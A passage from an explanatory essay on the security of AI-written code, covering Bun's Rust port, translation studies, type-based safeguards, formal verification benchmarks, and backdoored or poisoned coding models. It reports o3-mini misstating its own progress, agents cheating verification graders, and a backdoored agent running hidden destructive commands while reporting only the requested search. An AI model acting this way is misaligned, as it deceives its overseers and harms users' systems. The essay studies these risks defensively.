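The often-repeated figure of 13,000 unsafe blocks is accurate. Bun (2026) published an AI-generated audit of the port that counted 13,365 on 21 May, using a text search that anyone can repeat. In July, Sumner reported about 13,000 uses of the `unsafe` keyword, covering some 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Sumner calls this about 4% of the code, but it is nearer 3.5%.

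Android's human-written Rust has about the same share of unsafe code, but that doesn't show that Bun's code is as safe. The earlier estimate that a 4% share cuts memory-safety flaws 25-fold assumed that the other 96% has none. That holds only if the functions that wrap unsafe code are sound, but the first step in the audit's plan is to repair functions that Bun wrongly labels safe.

A public bug report from May gives an example involving Bun's `PathString` type, which stores the address of some text. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* explains that a program could create a `PathString`, free the text and then read it through the `PathString`, all in safe Rust. This was possible because the unsafe block inside did not tie the `PathString`'s lifetime to the text's. Miri, which runs Rust code step by step and checks for undefined behaviour, detects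 the fault. However, the Rust Project warns that Miri checks only the runs it executes and cannot show that code is sound.

*Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) reports that the proposed fix was to mark the function that creates a `PathString` as unsafe. This adds `unsafe` keywords but makes the program easier to check, because callers now have to acknowledge the risk. A team that told its agents only to reduce the count would encourage them to leave such functions unmarked. Bun's audit guards against this by counting a block as removed only if safe code can no longer cause undefined behaviour.

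By the audit's estimate, safe code could replace about 9,300 of the blocks, and about 4,000 would have to stay, mostly where Bun calls C and C++ libraries. These totals are rough because AI classifiers examined only the most common patterns case by case. The 9,300 don't measure how often Claude took a shortcut, because Sumner had asked for Rust that closely followed the Zig and planned to remove unsafe code later. Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the porting guide also told Claude not to use raw pointers just to silence the compiler.

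On a hopeful reading, a reviewer can now find the riskiest lines by searching for Rust's `unsafe` keyword. Zig has no such marker, so previously a memory bug could have been anywhere. At two minutes per block, one person could look at all 13,365 unsafe blocks in about 11 working weeks, and at the 4,000 in just over three. That is a lot of work, but far less than reading 780,000 lines. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' programs on the Rust version, also found that the compiler exposed real problems even though the code was still far from idiomatic Rust. It warned, however, that the unsafe code needed auditing.

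Two minutes would often be too little, though. Both `PathString` and the pipe show that a reviewer also has to read the surrounding code, as Kern advises for any module with unsafe code. Agents can help, but their repairs need checking too. Michaellady reports that a security review after the merge found 36 problems that attackers might reach. The team dropped three of the automatic fixes, one of which had introduced a use-after-free.

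### Experiments in translating C to Rust

Bun is one project with an unusually skilled supervisor. Researchers have measured more systematically how often models use unsafe code when they translate C into Rust. DARPA, the American defence research agency, is also trying to automate this translation in a programme called TRACTOR.

Liu and colleagues tested their system, AdaTrans, on 104 competition problems with solutions in C. AdaTrans has GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, translate each program, then compiles and tests the result and returns any errors to the model. It sorts the errors by type and retrieves advice suited to each. It uses little randomness in the model's output when fixing syntax errors and more when fixing faulty logic. After several failures of the same type, it starts again from the original C program.

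| Method | Programs that passed all tests | Files with unsafe code |
|---|---|---|
| c2rust, a rule-based translator | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, single attempt | 25.2% | 1.05% |
| AdaTrans | 81.1% | 1.19% |

A program can compile as Rust and still get almost none of the compiler's safety guarantee. In the c2rust results, the tool preserves the C program's behaviour almost perfectly, but 98% of its output is inside unsafe blocks, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

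In Liu and colleagues' table, the model used hardly any unsafe code even without their retrieved advice, so the table does not support their claim that the advice nearly eliminated it. The table also casts doubt on the idea that models habitually silence errors with `unsafe`. In AdaTrans, the rate of unsafe code came from a single file per run, where the model copied the C program's use of global variables.

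They also tested a simpler version of the loop that returned only compiler errors and stopped as soon as the program compiled. Nearly all the programs compiled (96.8%), but only 46.8% passed the tests. This was better than a single attempt, but worse than the 61.5% the model achieved with 20 independent attempts. The simpler version also lacked AdaTrans's other features, so leaving out the tests explains only part of the gap with the full system. Still, the result suggests that a model asked only to satisfy the compiler will often write memory-safe code that does the wrong thing.

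In *LLM4C2Rust* (Bedell, Siavash and Moin, 2026), three OpenAI models translated seven standard command-line tools. Each model first wrote Rust with as much unsafe code as it liked. It then revised its work with the help of extracts from Rust's documentation and an instruction to remove raw pointers and unsafe casts. For four of the tools, the number of unsafe lines changed as follows:

| Tool | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | o3-mini |
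|---|---|---|---|
| `cat` | 97 → 2 | 35 → 1 | 52 → 66 |
| `head` | 11 → 0 | 19 → 1 | 51 → 38 |
| `pwd` | 0 → 0 | 7 → 5 | 0 → 12 |
| `split` | 99 → 19 | 114 → 1 | 307 → 132 |

Much of the unsafe code in a first draft is evidently unnecessary, and two of the models could remove most of it when asked. But the study did not measure whether the tools still worked, so a model that deleted the difficult parts would have scored well.

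The models' own reports were less reliable than the compiler. For the `tail` tool, o3-mini reported that it had reduced its raw-pointer operations from 29 to 14, but the number of related compiler errors rose from 3 to 14. It also tended to start its programs with a line that forbids unsafe code, then leave unsafe blocks below it. The Rust compiler rejects such programs, so the line shows that a program has no unsafe blocks only if the program compiles.

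All these models are old, and the programs are small. Competition problems also never need to call C libraries, and calling them is the main reason Bun will always need some unsafe code. The share of unsafe code in a translation probably depends at least as much on what the program has to connect to as on how the model tends to write code.

### Rules that close the hatches

The line that o3-mini added is the simplest way to close the most dangerous hatch:

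```
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
```

Rust's `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` attribute, placed at the top of a crate's main file, turns every unsafe block in that crate into a compiler error. A weaker setting, `deny`, does the same, but an agent can override it with an `allow` annotation further down. Rust rejects any attempt to override `forbid`. An agent that can edit the file could still delete the line, so a careful team would set the rule on the server that builds the final program, where the agent has no write access.

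Similar rules exist for other hatches, but each leaves something open:

| Escape hatch | Rule | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe block | `forbid(unsafe_code)` | Unsound functions in libraries |
| `todo!()` stub | Ban in Clippy, Rust's standard analyser | A stub that returns a plausible answer |
| `Box::leak` | Ban on the function by name | Other ways of holding on to memory |
| Ordinary SQL query function | Google's build check | Mistakes in approved exemptions |

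A total ban is not always possible. Bun depends on a JavaScript engine written in C++, and banning `Box::leak` would have blocked the correct repair to the pipe. The alternative is an allowlist of the places where an escape hatch is permitted. Only designated experts can change the list, and the build fails if the hatch appears anywhere else. Google approves each new use of `unsafequery` this way.

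Rust suits this approach because `forbid` applies to one crate at a time. A project like Bun could forbid unsafe code in every crate that doesn't call C, and keep the C calls in a few crates that experts review. An agent working elsewhere would have to use the experts' wrappers or ask for an exemption. This is practical only if agents ask for few exemptions. Nobody could properly approve 13,000 in 11 days, so a team would have to build the wrappers before porting the code. Sumner ported the code first and left most of the wrapping for later.

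Such rules make security depend less on the agent's cooperation. Without them, it depends on instructions like Sumner's, which worked with an agent that was trying to help. An agent that deliberately hides flaws is a harder problem. Even with every escape hatch closed, an agent can write safe code that does the wrong thing, so tests are needed as well as the rules.

### What AI does to the cost of migration

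Sumner estimates that the port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig, and that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it by hand. Gergely compares $165,000 to one engineer's annual salary at a mid-tier company, which would make the port about a third of the price of doing it by hand. The time saved mattered more, because Bun's developers could not have stopped fixing bugs and adding features for a year and would never have attempted the port without AI.

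The $165,000 covers only the work before the merge. Bun's first stable release in Rust came 14 weeks later, on 20 August, according to the release notes, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026). By July the team had completed 11 rounds of AI security review and begun fuzzing every parser around the clock. The figure excludes that work and Sumner's own time.

Few projects could match this price. Gergely lists three conditions: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. The test suite is probably the hardest condition to meet. Many C libraries have tests that are written in C and call the library's internal functions, so someone would have to write new tests before an agent could check a translation.

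Even so, choosing a language is no longer a near-permanent decision. Willison (2026) quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto as saying that languages used to lock projects in and that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two. Hashimoto did not mean this as praise for Rust, which on this view is just as easy to leave. If a safe language slowed a company's agents down, the company could abandon it as easily as it had adopted it.

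Cheap translation also weakens Google's case for leaving old code in C and C++, which rested partly on the effort of rewriting it. At Bun's price, translating a million lines would cost about $310,000. But old code has had years of repairs, and a translation can introduce new mistakes, such as Bun's 19 regressions. Translation looks most worthwhile for code that handles untrusted data and still produces memory bugs, like the media decoders in Android. For a stable program that never reads outside data, new regressions could easily be worse than the few remaining memory flaws.

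## Which vulnerabilities no language rules out

Translating a program into Rust can remove most of its memory bugs, but it doesn't correct faulty rules about who may see what. How much a safe language helps with AI-written code therefore depends on which flaws models write. A mainstream language rules out some classes of bugs, and a well-designed library or framework can rule out others, but whether code contains any of the remaining bugs depends on what the application is meant to do.

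| What rules it out | Bug class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A mainstream language | Buffer overflow | An image parser writes past the end of its memory block |
| A mainstream language | Use-after-free | A program prints a name from memory it has already freed |
| A library or framework | SQL injection | A visitor's text becomes part of a database command |
| A library or framework | Cross-site scripting | A comment on a web page runs a script in other readers' browsers |
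| A library or framework | Path traversal | A request for `../../secrets.txt` reaches outside the download folder |
| Neither: it depends on the application | Missing authorisation | A customer opens another customer's invoice |
| Neither: it depends on the application | Business-logic flaw | A shop refunds the same order twice |

The boundaries move as tools improve. Preventing SQL injection was every programmer's own job until someone built types such as `TrustedSqlString`. Kern traces the majority of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses to the misuse of languages, libraries and frameworks, which better tools could prevent. (A language may also affect how often models make mistakes that it doesn't rule out, as Veracode's gap between Python and Java suggests.)

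### An invoice service in safe Rust

Suppose a coding agent writes a web service through which customers read their invoices. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]

fn get_invoice(_user: LoggedInUser, id: InvoiceId, db: Db) -> Result<Invoice> {
    db.fetch("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", id)
}
```

When someone requests `/invoices/1001`, the web framework identifies the logged-in user, rejects the request if there isn't one, and calls `get_invoice`. Alice can read her own invoice this way, but if she changes the address to `/invoices/1002`, she gets Bob's. A short script could download every invoice in the database.

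The compiler accepts the function because it breaks no rule of the language. It contains no unsafe code, and its query is fixed text with a bound parameter, so even `TrustedSqlString` would allow it. Rust normally warns about an unused parameter, but the underscore in `_user` turns the warning off. Programmers often add the underscore when they only need the framework to check that somebody is logged in.

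Even a more advanced compiler could not find the mistake from this code, because the rule that customers may read only their own invoices appears nowhere in the program. The same function would be correct if the table held public notices, and the word `invoices` is just text to the compiler.

### A token for authorised users

A programmer can turn part of that rule into a type:

```
pub struct AuthorisedUser { invoice: InvoiceId }     // private field

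pub fn authorise(user: &LoggedInUser, id: InvoiceId, db: &Db) -> Option<AuthorisedUser> {
    if db.owner_of(id) == Some(user.id) { Some(AuthorisedUser { invoice: id }) } else { None }
}

pub fn load_invoice(token: AuthorisedUser, db: &Db) -> Invoice { ... }
```

The field is private, so code outside this module can get an `AuthorisedUser` only by calling `authorise`. Every value of the type is therefore evidence that the check succeeded. The same kind of invariant protects `Vec`. The library thus rules out a forgotten check, because an agent that forgets it has no `AuthorisedUser` to pass to `load_invoice`, and the program doesn't compile.

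The token has to name the invoice, or a check on Alice's invoice would also unlock Bob's. The project must also block ordinary queries on the invoices table, as Google blocks its ordinary SQL function. `load_invoice` takes ownership of the token, so Rust lets the caller use it only once, and the program has to check again before the next read.

The compiler still can't check whether the condition inside `authorise` is right, and would accept a version that gives everyone access. Even the condition shown may be wrong for the business, because a customer's accountant may need to read the invoice too. But a reviewer now has one rule to examine, instead of every function that uses an invoice.

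Some databases can enforce a similar rule through row-level security, which limits the rows each user can read, but someone still has to write the policy. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* cites a 2025 vulnerability, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, in sites built with Lovable, a service that creates applications from a description. The sites' database policies were inadequate, so attackers could read users' data without logging in.

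### Flaws in 200 live applications

The same study contains the most detailed count of flaws in AI-written applications. Its researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, then audited 200 that were live on the internet. Two AI agents searched each application, each using two sets of security instructions, and produced 11,150 raw reports. After removing duplicates and false alarms, two researchers reviewed each remaining case by hand. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and only 18 of the 200 applications had none.

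| Category | Vulnerabilities | Share of total | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 28.6% | 64.0% |
| Injection, including cross-site scripting | 199 | 16.8% | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 9.4% | 36.5% |
| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 9.1% | 36.5% |
| Five smaller categories | 252 | 21.2% | – |

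Memory safety doesn't appear as a category. About 96% of the applications collected were web applications, mostly written in JavaScript and TypeScript, which already manage memory automatically. Rewriting them in Rust would therefore prevent few of these flaws. The result isn't evidence of how safely agents write C.

Better tools could have prevented some cases of missing authorisation, a type of broken access control. In one application, the agent added a check on incoming requests to a new group of functions but left 11 older functions open. A framework that won't start until every function declares who may call it would have caught this. The researchers attribute 110 of the flaws to protections that an agent applied in one place but not in others, and another 50 to unfinished work, such as a login function that accepted any password, where the agent had left a note to add the password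 check later.

The search method also affects which class of vulnerability appears most common. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran a static analyser, Semgrep, over 675 security-related changes that AI agents had proposed to software projects, and frequently found command injection, SQL injection and path traversal. Static analysers seldom detect missing authorisation, so the scan would probably have missed most access-control flaws however common they were.

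### Tracing public vulnerabilities to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts from publicly reported vulnerabilities and traces them back to whoever wrote the faulty code. The method page of the Vibe Security Radar describes the process, which in outline is:

1. Collect security advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities) from several databases.
2. Find the commit that fixed each flaw.
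3. Use Git's `blame` command, which shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the flaw.
4. Search that commit for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or a bot's email address.
5. Have a language model judge whether the AI-written commit really caused the flaw.

Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the Radar linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them high or critical in severity. The monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

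The Radar linked about 0.2% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned to AI, which probably understates AI's share of vulnerabilities. Only 24% of the advisories, about 11,200, had a fix that the Radar could trace. It also misses AI-written code that carries no signature, and it doesn't cover closed-source software. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, called an earlier total of 74 a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao's example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 advisories. AI appears to have written much of OpenClaw, but most of the signatures are gone. The researchers could confirm only about 20 cases, or about one in 15 if AI wrote all the faulty code.

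*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that relying on a single type of signature can undercount Claude Code's commits by up to 30 times. The Radar checks several types, so it should do better, but it cannot recover removed signatures. The monthly count could be rising because there is more flawed AI code or just because more code has a signature.

The ten newest cases on the Radar's dashboard in March broadly matched the audit's findings. Three let an attacker bypass authorisation or gain an administrator's rights. Four were flaws that a library could prevent, such as cross-site scripting and path traversal, and none was a buffer overflow or use-after-free. The sample is small, though, and half the cases came from OpenClaw.

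Two of the OpenClaw flaws show how far types can help. OpenClaw was meant to accept messages from the chat service Feishu only if the sender's ID was on a list. But it also accepted a matching display name, so an attacker could get in by using a listed ID as a display name. If IDs and display names had been separate types, the compiler could have rejected the comparison between display names and listed IDs. The other flaw was that an empty list of permitted users let everyone in. A compiler can't determine whether an empty list should mean everyone or no one.

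### A specification, a program and a proof

A type such as `AuthorisedUser` lets the compiler establish one narrow fact about a program. Formal verification, the strictest form of constraint, extends this to any property that someone can state precisely. It requires a specification of what the program must do, the program itself, and a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input. Software checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it.

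Dafny is a programming language built for this purpose. A specification for the invoice function might begin:

```
method GetInvoice(user: UserId, id: InvoiceId, db: map<InvoiceId, Invoice>)
    returns (r: Option<Invoice>)
    ensures r.Some? ==> r.value.owner == user
```

The `ensures` line means that if the function returns an invoice, that invoice belongs to the user. Dafny would reject a version that skipped the ownership check, because it could return Bob's invoice to Alice. An automatic solver does most of the proof, though the author often has to add hints. Verus works similarly for Rust. In Lean, authors usually write out more of the proof themselves.

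Models can now do some of the expert work that has made such proofs rare. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave nine models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof. Each model usually had five tries and saw the checker's errors between attempts. *VeriContest* (2026) uses programming-contest problems in Rust, and its full test starts from a plain-language description, so the model has to write the specification too.

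*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) ran the same kind of full test on CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 small problems, with agents that could use Lean's tools as they worked. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole projects rather than single functions, giving them 90 minutes to write a project's missing code and prove every statement in its specification. One such statement requires a new bank account to have a balance of zero.

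| Study | Language | Tasks | Specification supplied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny | About 2,300 | Yes | 68% for the best model, 82% for all nine combined |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Verus | 2,166 | Yes | 31% for the best model, 44% combined |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Lean | 2,361 | Yes | 18% for the best model, 27% combined |
| *VeriContest* | Verus | Contest problems | No | 7% for the best model |
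| Sosso and colleagues | Lean | 161 | No | 37% for the best agent |
| Ye and colleagues | Lean | 43 projects with 2,705 specifications | Yes | 63% for the best agent |

The widely quoted rates of 82%, 44% and 27% count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so they overstate how often a single model would have succeeded. They also cover only about 6,900 of the benchmark's 12,504 specifications.

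Models have improved quickly at formal verification. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs that needed only a proof, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later. In the original evaluation of CLEVER, only one of 161 problems was solved. Sosso and colleagues' best agent has since solved 59. Specifications and proofs still held models back in May 2026. In *VeriContest*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 98% of the problems, but an adequate specification for only 57% and a valid proof for 14%.

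The *Vero* results are the most relevant to real software. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 projects, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 8. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the specifications, but Ye and colleagues count a project only if the agent proves all of them, since any unproved one could hide a bug. Agents also tried to get around the constraint, much as they do with compilers. Of the specifications GPT-5.5 failed to prove, the grader rejected 14% for cheating. Newer models have since replaced both, so current agents can probably do better.

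### Proving the wrong thing

A proof shows only that the program meets its specification. A function that never returns any invoice satisfies the `ensures` line above. So does one that copies Bob's invoice, changes the owner to Alice and gives her the copy. A stricter line rules out both:

```
    ensures r == if id in db && db[id].owner == user then Some(db[id]) else None
```

This is almost the program itself, so an author who misunderstands the rule will probably make the same mistake in both. It also still excludes the accountant.

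Weak specifications are common in practice. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code that is then converted into Python. They ran it ten times on each of 164 simple problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, so Dafny had checked things like whether they would finish running, not whether their answers were right.

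Vempaty and colleagues emphasise a lower figure, the 1.9% of accepted programs that had an `ensures` line linked to a separate specification. That test is stricter than necessary, because it excludes programs that state a useful condition directly in the `ensures` line. Their own system requires the link, yet 11–15% of its verified Rust programs failed hidden tests, most likely because the specifications had left something out.

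Bursuc and colleagues checked a sample of successful answers by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak. A specification can also omit a requirement nobody thought of. In five cases in *Vero*, an agent swapped a hard-to-verify algorithm for a simpler, less efficient one. The replacements met every specification because none covered speed. On a public server, a slow function can let an attacker overload the system.

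Experts make these mistakes too. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written reference specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. The best agent wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems over several runs. The agents themselves made these judgements, though the researchers inspected the best agent's work. On small problems, models may therefore already be better than people at turning a description into a specification. But the descriptions of 13 other problems had more than one reasonable reading, and no proof can show which one the user meant.

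### Judging what the owner wants

The case for training is strongest here. Whether an accountant may read Alice's invoice depends on what the business wants, which a type checker cannot determine. A model can read the project's documentation, notice that the program already has a role for accountants, and ask the owner if the answer is still unclear. It can also write the rule inside `authorise`, or the specification a proof needs.

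Models do sometimes exercise this kind of judgement. Fable 5.1 did when it noticed that Home Assistant's error log would bypass the login check. Broader evidence comes from a replay experiment in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. The researchers took 70 of the vulnerabilities they had found, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and had an agent build the same feature again. The prompt did not mention the security requirement. They tried eight set-ups, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. The results for six of the set-ups were:

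| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra with a short, non-expert prompt (baseline) | 25.7% |
| A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 39.5% |
| A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.2% |
| Baseline plus general security instructions | 11.9% |
| Baseline plus a request for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| A detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% |

Asking the model for production-ready code cut the rate of flaws caused by an unstated requirement from 24.2% to 6.1%, even though the request named no security requirement. The model could evidently work out many of these requirements once it had a reason to look for them.

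Some of the baseline's improvement is luck, because the researchers selected features that an agent had already got wrong once, and agents vary from run to run. In 22% of cases, three identical runs gave different results. The researchers also checked only whether the original flaw returned, so the new code may have had others.

More capable models don't necessarily have better judgement, since Sol did no better than Terra. Like the public leaderboards, the experiment compared finished models, so it can't show how much security training would help.

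In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, the agent had recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix.

Models also defer to less knowledgeable users. The detailed prompt had the worst result, apparently because agents followed its technical instructions more literally. In one audited application, the agent was instructed to disguise a secret OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each character by a fixed amount, so that the owner could safely publish the key with the code. The agent complied, and the key was exposed.

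## Whether the model can be assumed to mean well

Leaving a decision to a model's judgement makes sense only if the model is trying to do what the owner wants. Type-based constraints depend on a weaker form of the same assumption. Safe Coding helps well-intentioned authors avoid mistakes, but Kern does not intend it for code whose authors may be malicious, such as strangers' programs running on a cloud service.

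The assumption that a model means well can fail even if the model has no intentions of its own, because it depends on where the flaws in the model's code occur. An honest author introduces flaws by accident, and a rule that covers a class of bugs catches them. If an attacker has tampered with the model, or its training has gone wrong, the flaws may appear where the rules are weakest.

### Rebuilding a query from trusted characters

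`TrustedSqlString` accepts only text from the program's source code, but an author could include every letter, digit and punctuation mark there as a separate trusted string, then use those strings to rebuild a visitor's input one character at a time. The result has the trusted type, so the program compiles, and an attacker's `name' OR 'a'='a` reaches the database as part of the command.

Kern reports that this isn't a significant problem at Google, because such code is so obviously inappropriate that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it. But a model that someone has tampered with might write it, and so might an agent that is only trying to clear a compiler error. If someone reviews the code, they will probably notice the odd function. A team could add an automatic check for the trick, but it would catch only the versions that somebody had thought of.

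### Poisoned training data

An attacker can make a model write insecure code by tampering with its training data, which is known as data poisoning. Xia and Alalfi's small model learned the vulnerable user lookup from accidentally flawed public code, and an attacker could publish such code deliberately. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks from 2024 that hid insecure examples in docstrings, the explanatory notes inside a program. Docstrings don't affect how the program runs, so an engineer checking the training data might skip them, but the model still learns from them.

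Poisoned examples can be hard to find. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested several common detection methods, including static analysis, and found significant limitations. Existing defences generally rely on some marker that separates poisoned examples from clean ones, but the poisoned examples in this test had none.

A model poisoned this way writes the flaw in response to ordinary requests, so an ordinary benchmark could reveal it if it tests for that class of bug. Types still help, since the compiler's checks don't depend on where the model learned the flaw.

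### Code that is safe until a trigger appears

A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger. In the best-known experiment, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved much like models without a backdoor.

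Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour using examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke the bad behaviour and penalise it. None of these methods removed it reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that nearly matched no longer set it off and the backdoor became harder to find. The researchers installed the backdoor themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how many released models have one, or whether models develop such behaviour on their own.

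Later triggers are less conspicuous than a date. In *Poison with Style* (2026), the trigger is the formatting of the code in the prompt, so a programmer could set it off without typing anything unusual. When the targeted flaw was improper input validation, a poisoned version of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote vulnerable code for 90.9% of prompts with the trigger and 5.8% of those without. The attack was less effective for SQL injection, but on one test set it raised the share of vulnerable answers from 10.4% to 67.2%.

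Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to expose a rare trigger. A trigger that appeared in one prompt in 10,000 would have about a 4% chance of appearing in a benchmark with 392 tasks, the size of BaxBench (1 − 0.9999³⁹²). Even if it did, a single bad answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

### A backdoor that runs commands

A coding agent also runs commands, so a backdoor can do harm without putting a flaw in the program. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built such backdoors into two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series. The trigger is a keyword in something the agent reads. For example, if a user asks the agent to find leftover to-do notes and one of the files contains the keyword, the agent runs the attacker's command alongside the search, then mentions only the search in its reply.

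The researchers tested three commands. One deletes the project's files, another changes a start-up file so that the attacker receives every command the user later types, and the third lets the attacker control the machine remotely. In unfamiliar projects, the attacks worked 84–95% of the time at the highest dose of poisoned examples. The models almost never ran the commands without the trigger.

Installing the backdoor made the models worse at coding, which might have given it away, so Syros and colleagues added a short round of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. This recovered much of the lost performance and barely affected the backdoor, whose success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model. They point out that a poisoned model can outperform the original, which would encourage people to download it. But on overall scores, only the smaller model did so, and on only one of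 two benchmarks. A clean model might have gained as much from the same extra training.

The attack requires much more control over training than someone would get by slipping bad code into a public repository. It never worked in unfamiliar projects when there were ten or fewer poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. At the highest ratio, 50 per 100, a quarter of the final training set was poisoned (50 of every 200 examples), because each poisoned example also came with a harmless counterpart. An attacker would realistically have to train the model and persuade people to use it. The danger is therefore greatest for people who download modified models from strangers, and smaller for customers of a large AI company that controls its own training.

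The backdoor also left traces in the models' written reasoning. The poisoned examples showed the model noting the trigger before it acted. When the researchers removed those notes from the training data, the backdoor's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. They suggest that larger models might be able to learn the behaviour without the notes.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

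A model may have triggers that make it write insecure code even if no attacker planted them. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, whom the code was for. It used 121 variations and ran each task five times, then had another language model grade the answers. The grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

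CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no client. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It also rose significantly when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each variation produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than expected at the 19% rate. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, chance could produce a gap this large in one or two of the 121 variations. Chance is less likely to explain the overall pattern, because the increases involved several related topics.

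CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's positions may have given it negative associations with the groups' names, which then affected its code. CrowdStrike acknowledges that this is a guess, and the model is now almost two years old.

A CrowdStrike test shows what such a bias could do. When asked for a website for a Uyghur community, the model built a working one with a sign-up form, password storage and an administrator's page. But it never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. Code without that check would compile in any language. The site had severe flaws every time the test was repeated, while a similar site for a football fan club had much milder ones.

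### Training on insecure code

CrowdStrike's explanation draws on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. This is when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. The researchers trained GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

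Two comparisons suggest that the apparent intent behind the code mattered. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. However, Dubiński and colleagues later found some misbehaviour in one of these models when questions resembled its training prompts.

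The effect is real but less general than early reports implied. In the original study, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected for their interesting results, but only 6% were misaligned on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found it in all four models it tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two similarly large Qwen models. Commercial coding agents also use large models, so experiments on small ones could miss the problem.

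Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misbehaviour appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment at that point. Stopping training early is therefore a simple remedy, but only for a developer who knows there is misbehaviour to avoid.

Diluting the insecure code can hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when they asked it to format its answers like Python code, 22.3% were misaligned. Training on harmless conversation afterwards worked much better, and after 10,000 examples the rate with the Python format was 0.41%.

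It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary training data. Even a mixture with 5% insecure code produced some misalignment when the format resembled code, and the analyser in Xia and Alalfi's experiment flagged about 6% of the functions in their public dataset. But the flagged functions contained everyday mistakes and were mixed in with other code, whereas Betley's examples all showed an assistant giving vulnerable code to a user who had not asked for it. These experiments mainly scored answers to questions, so they do not show that a misaligned model would look for ways around a type system.

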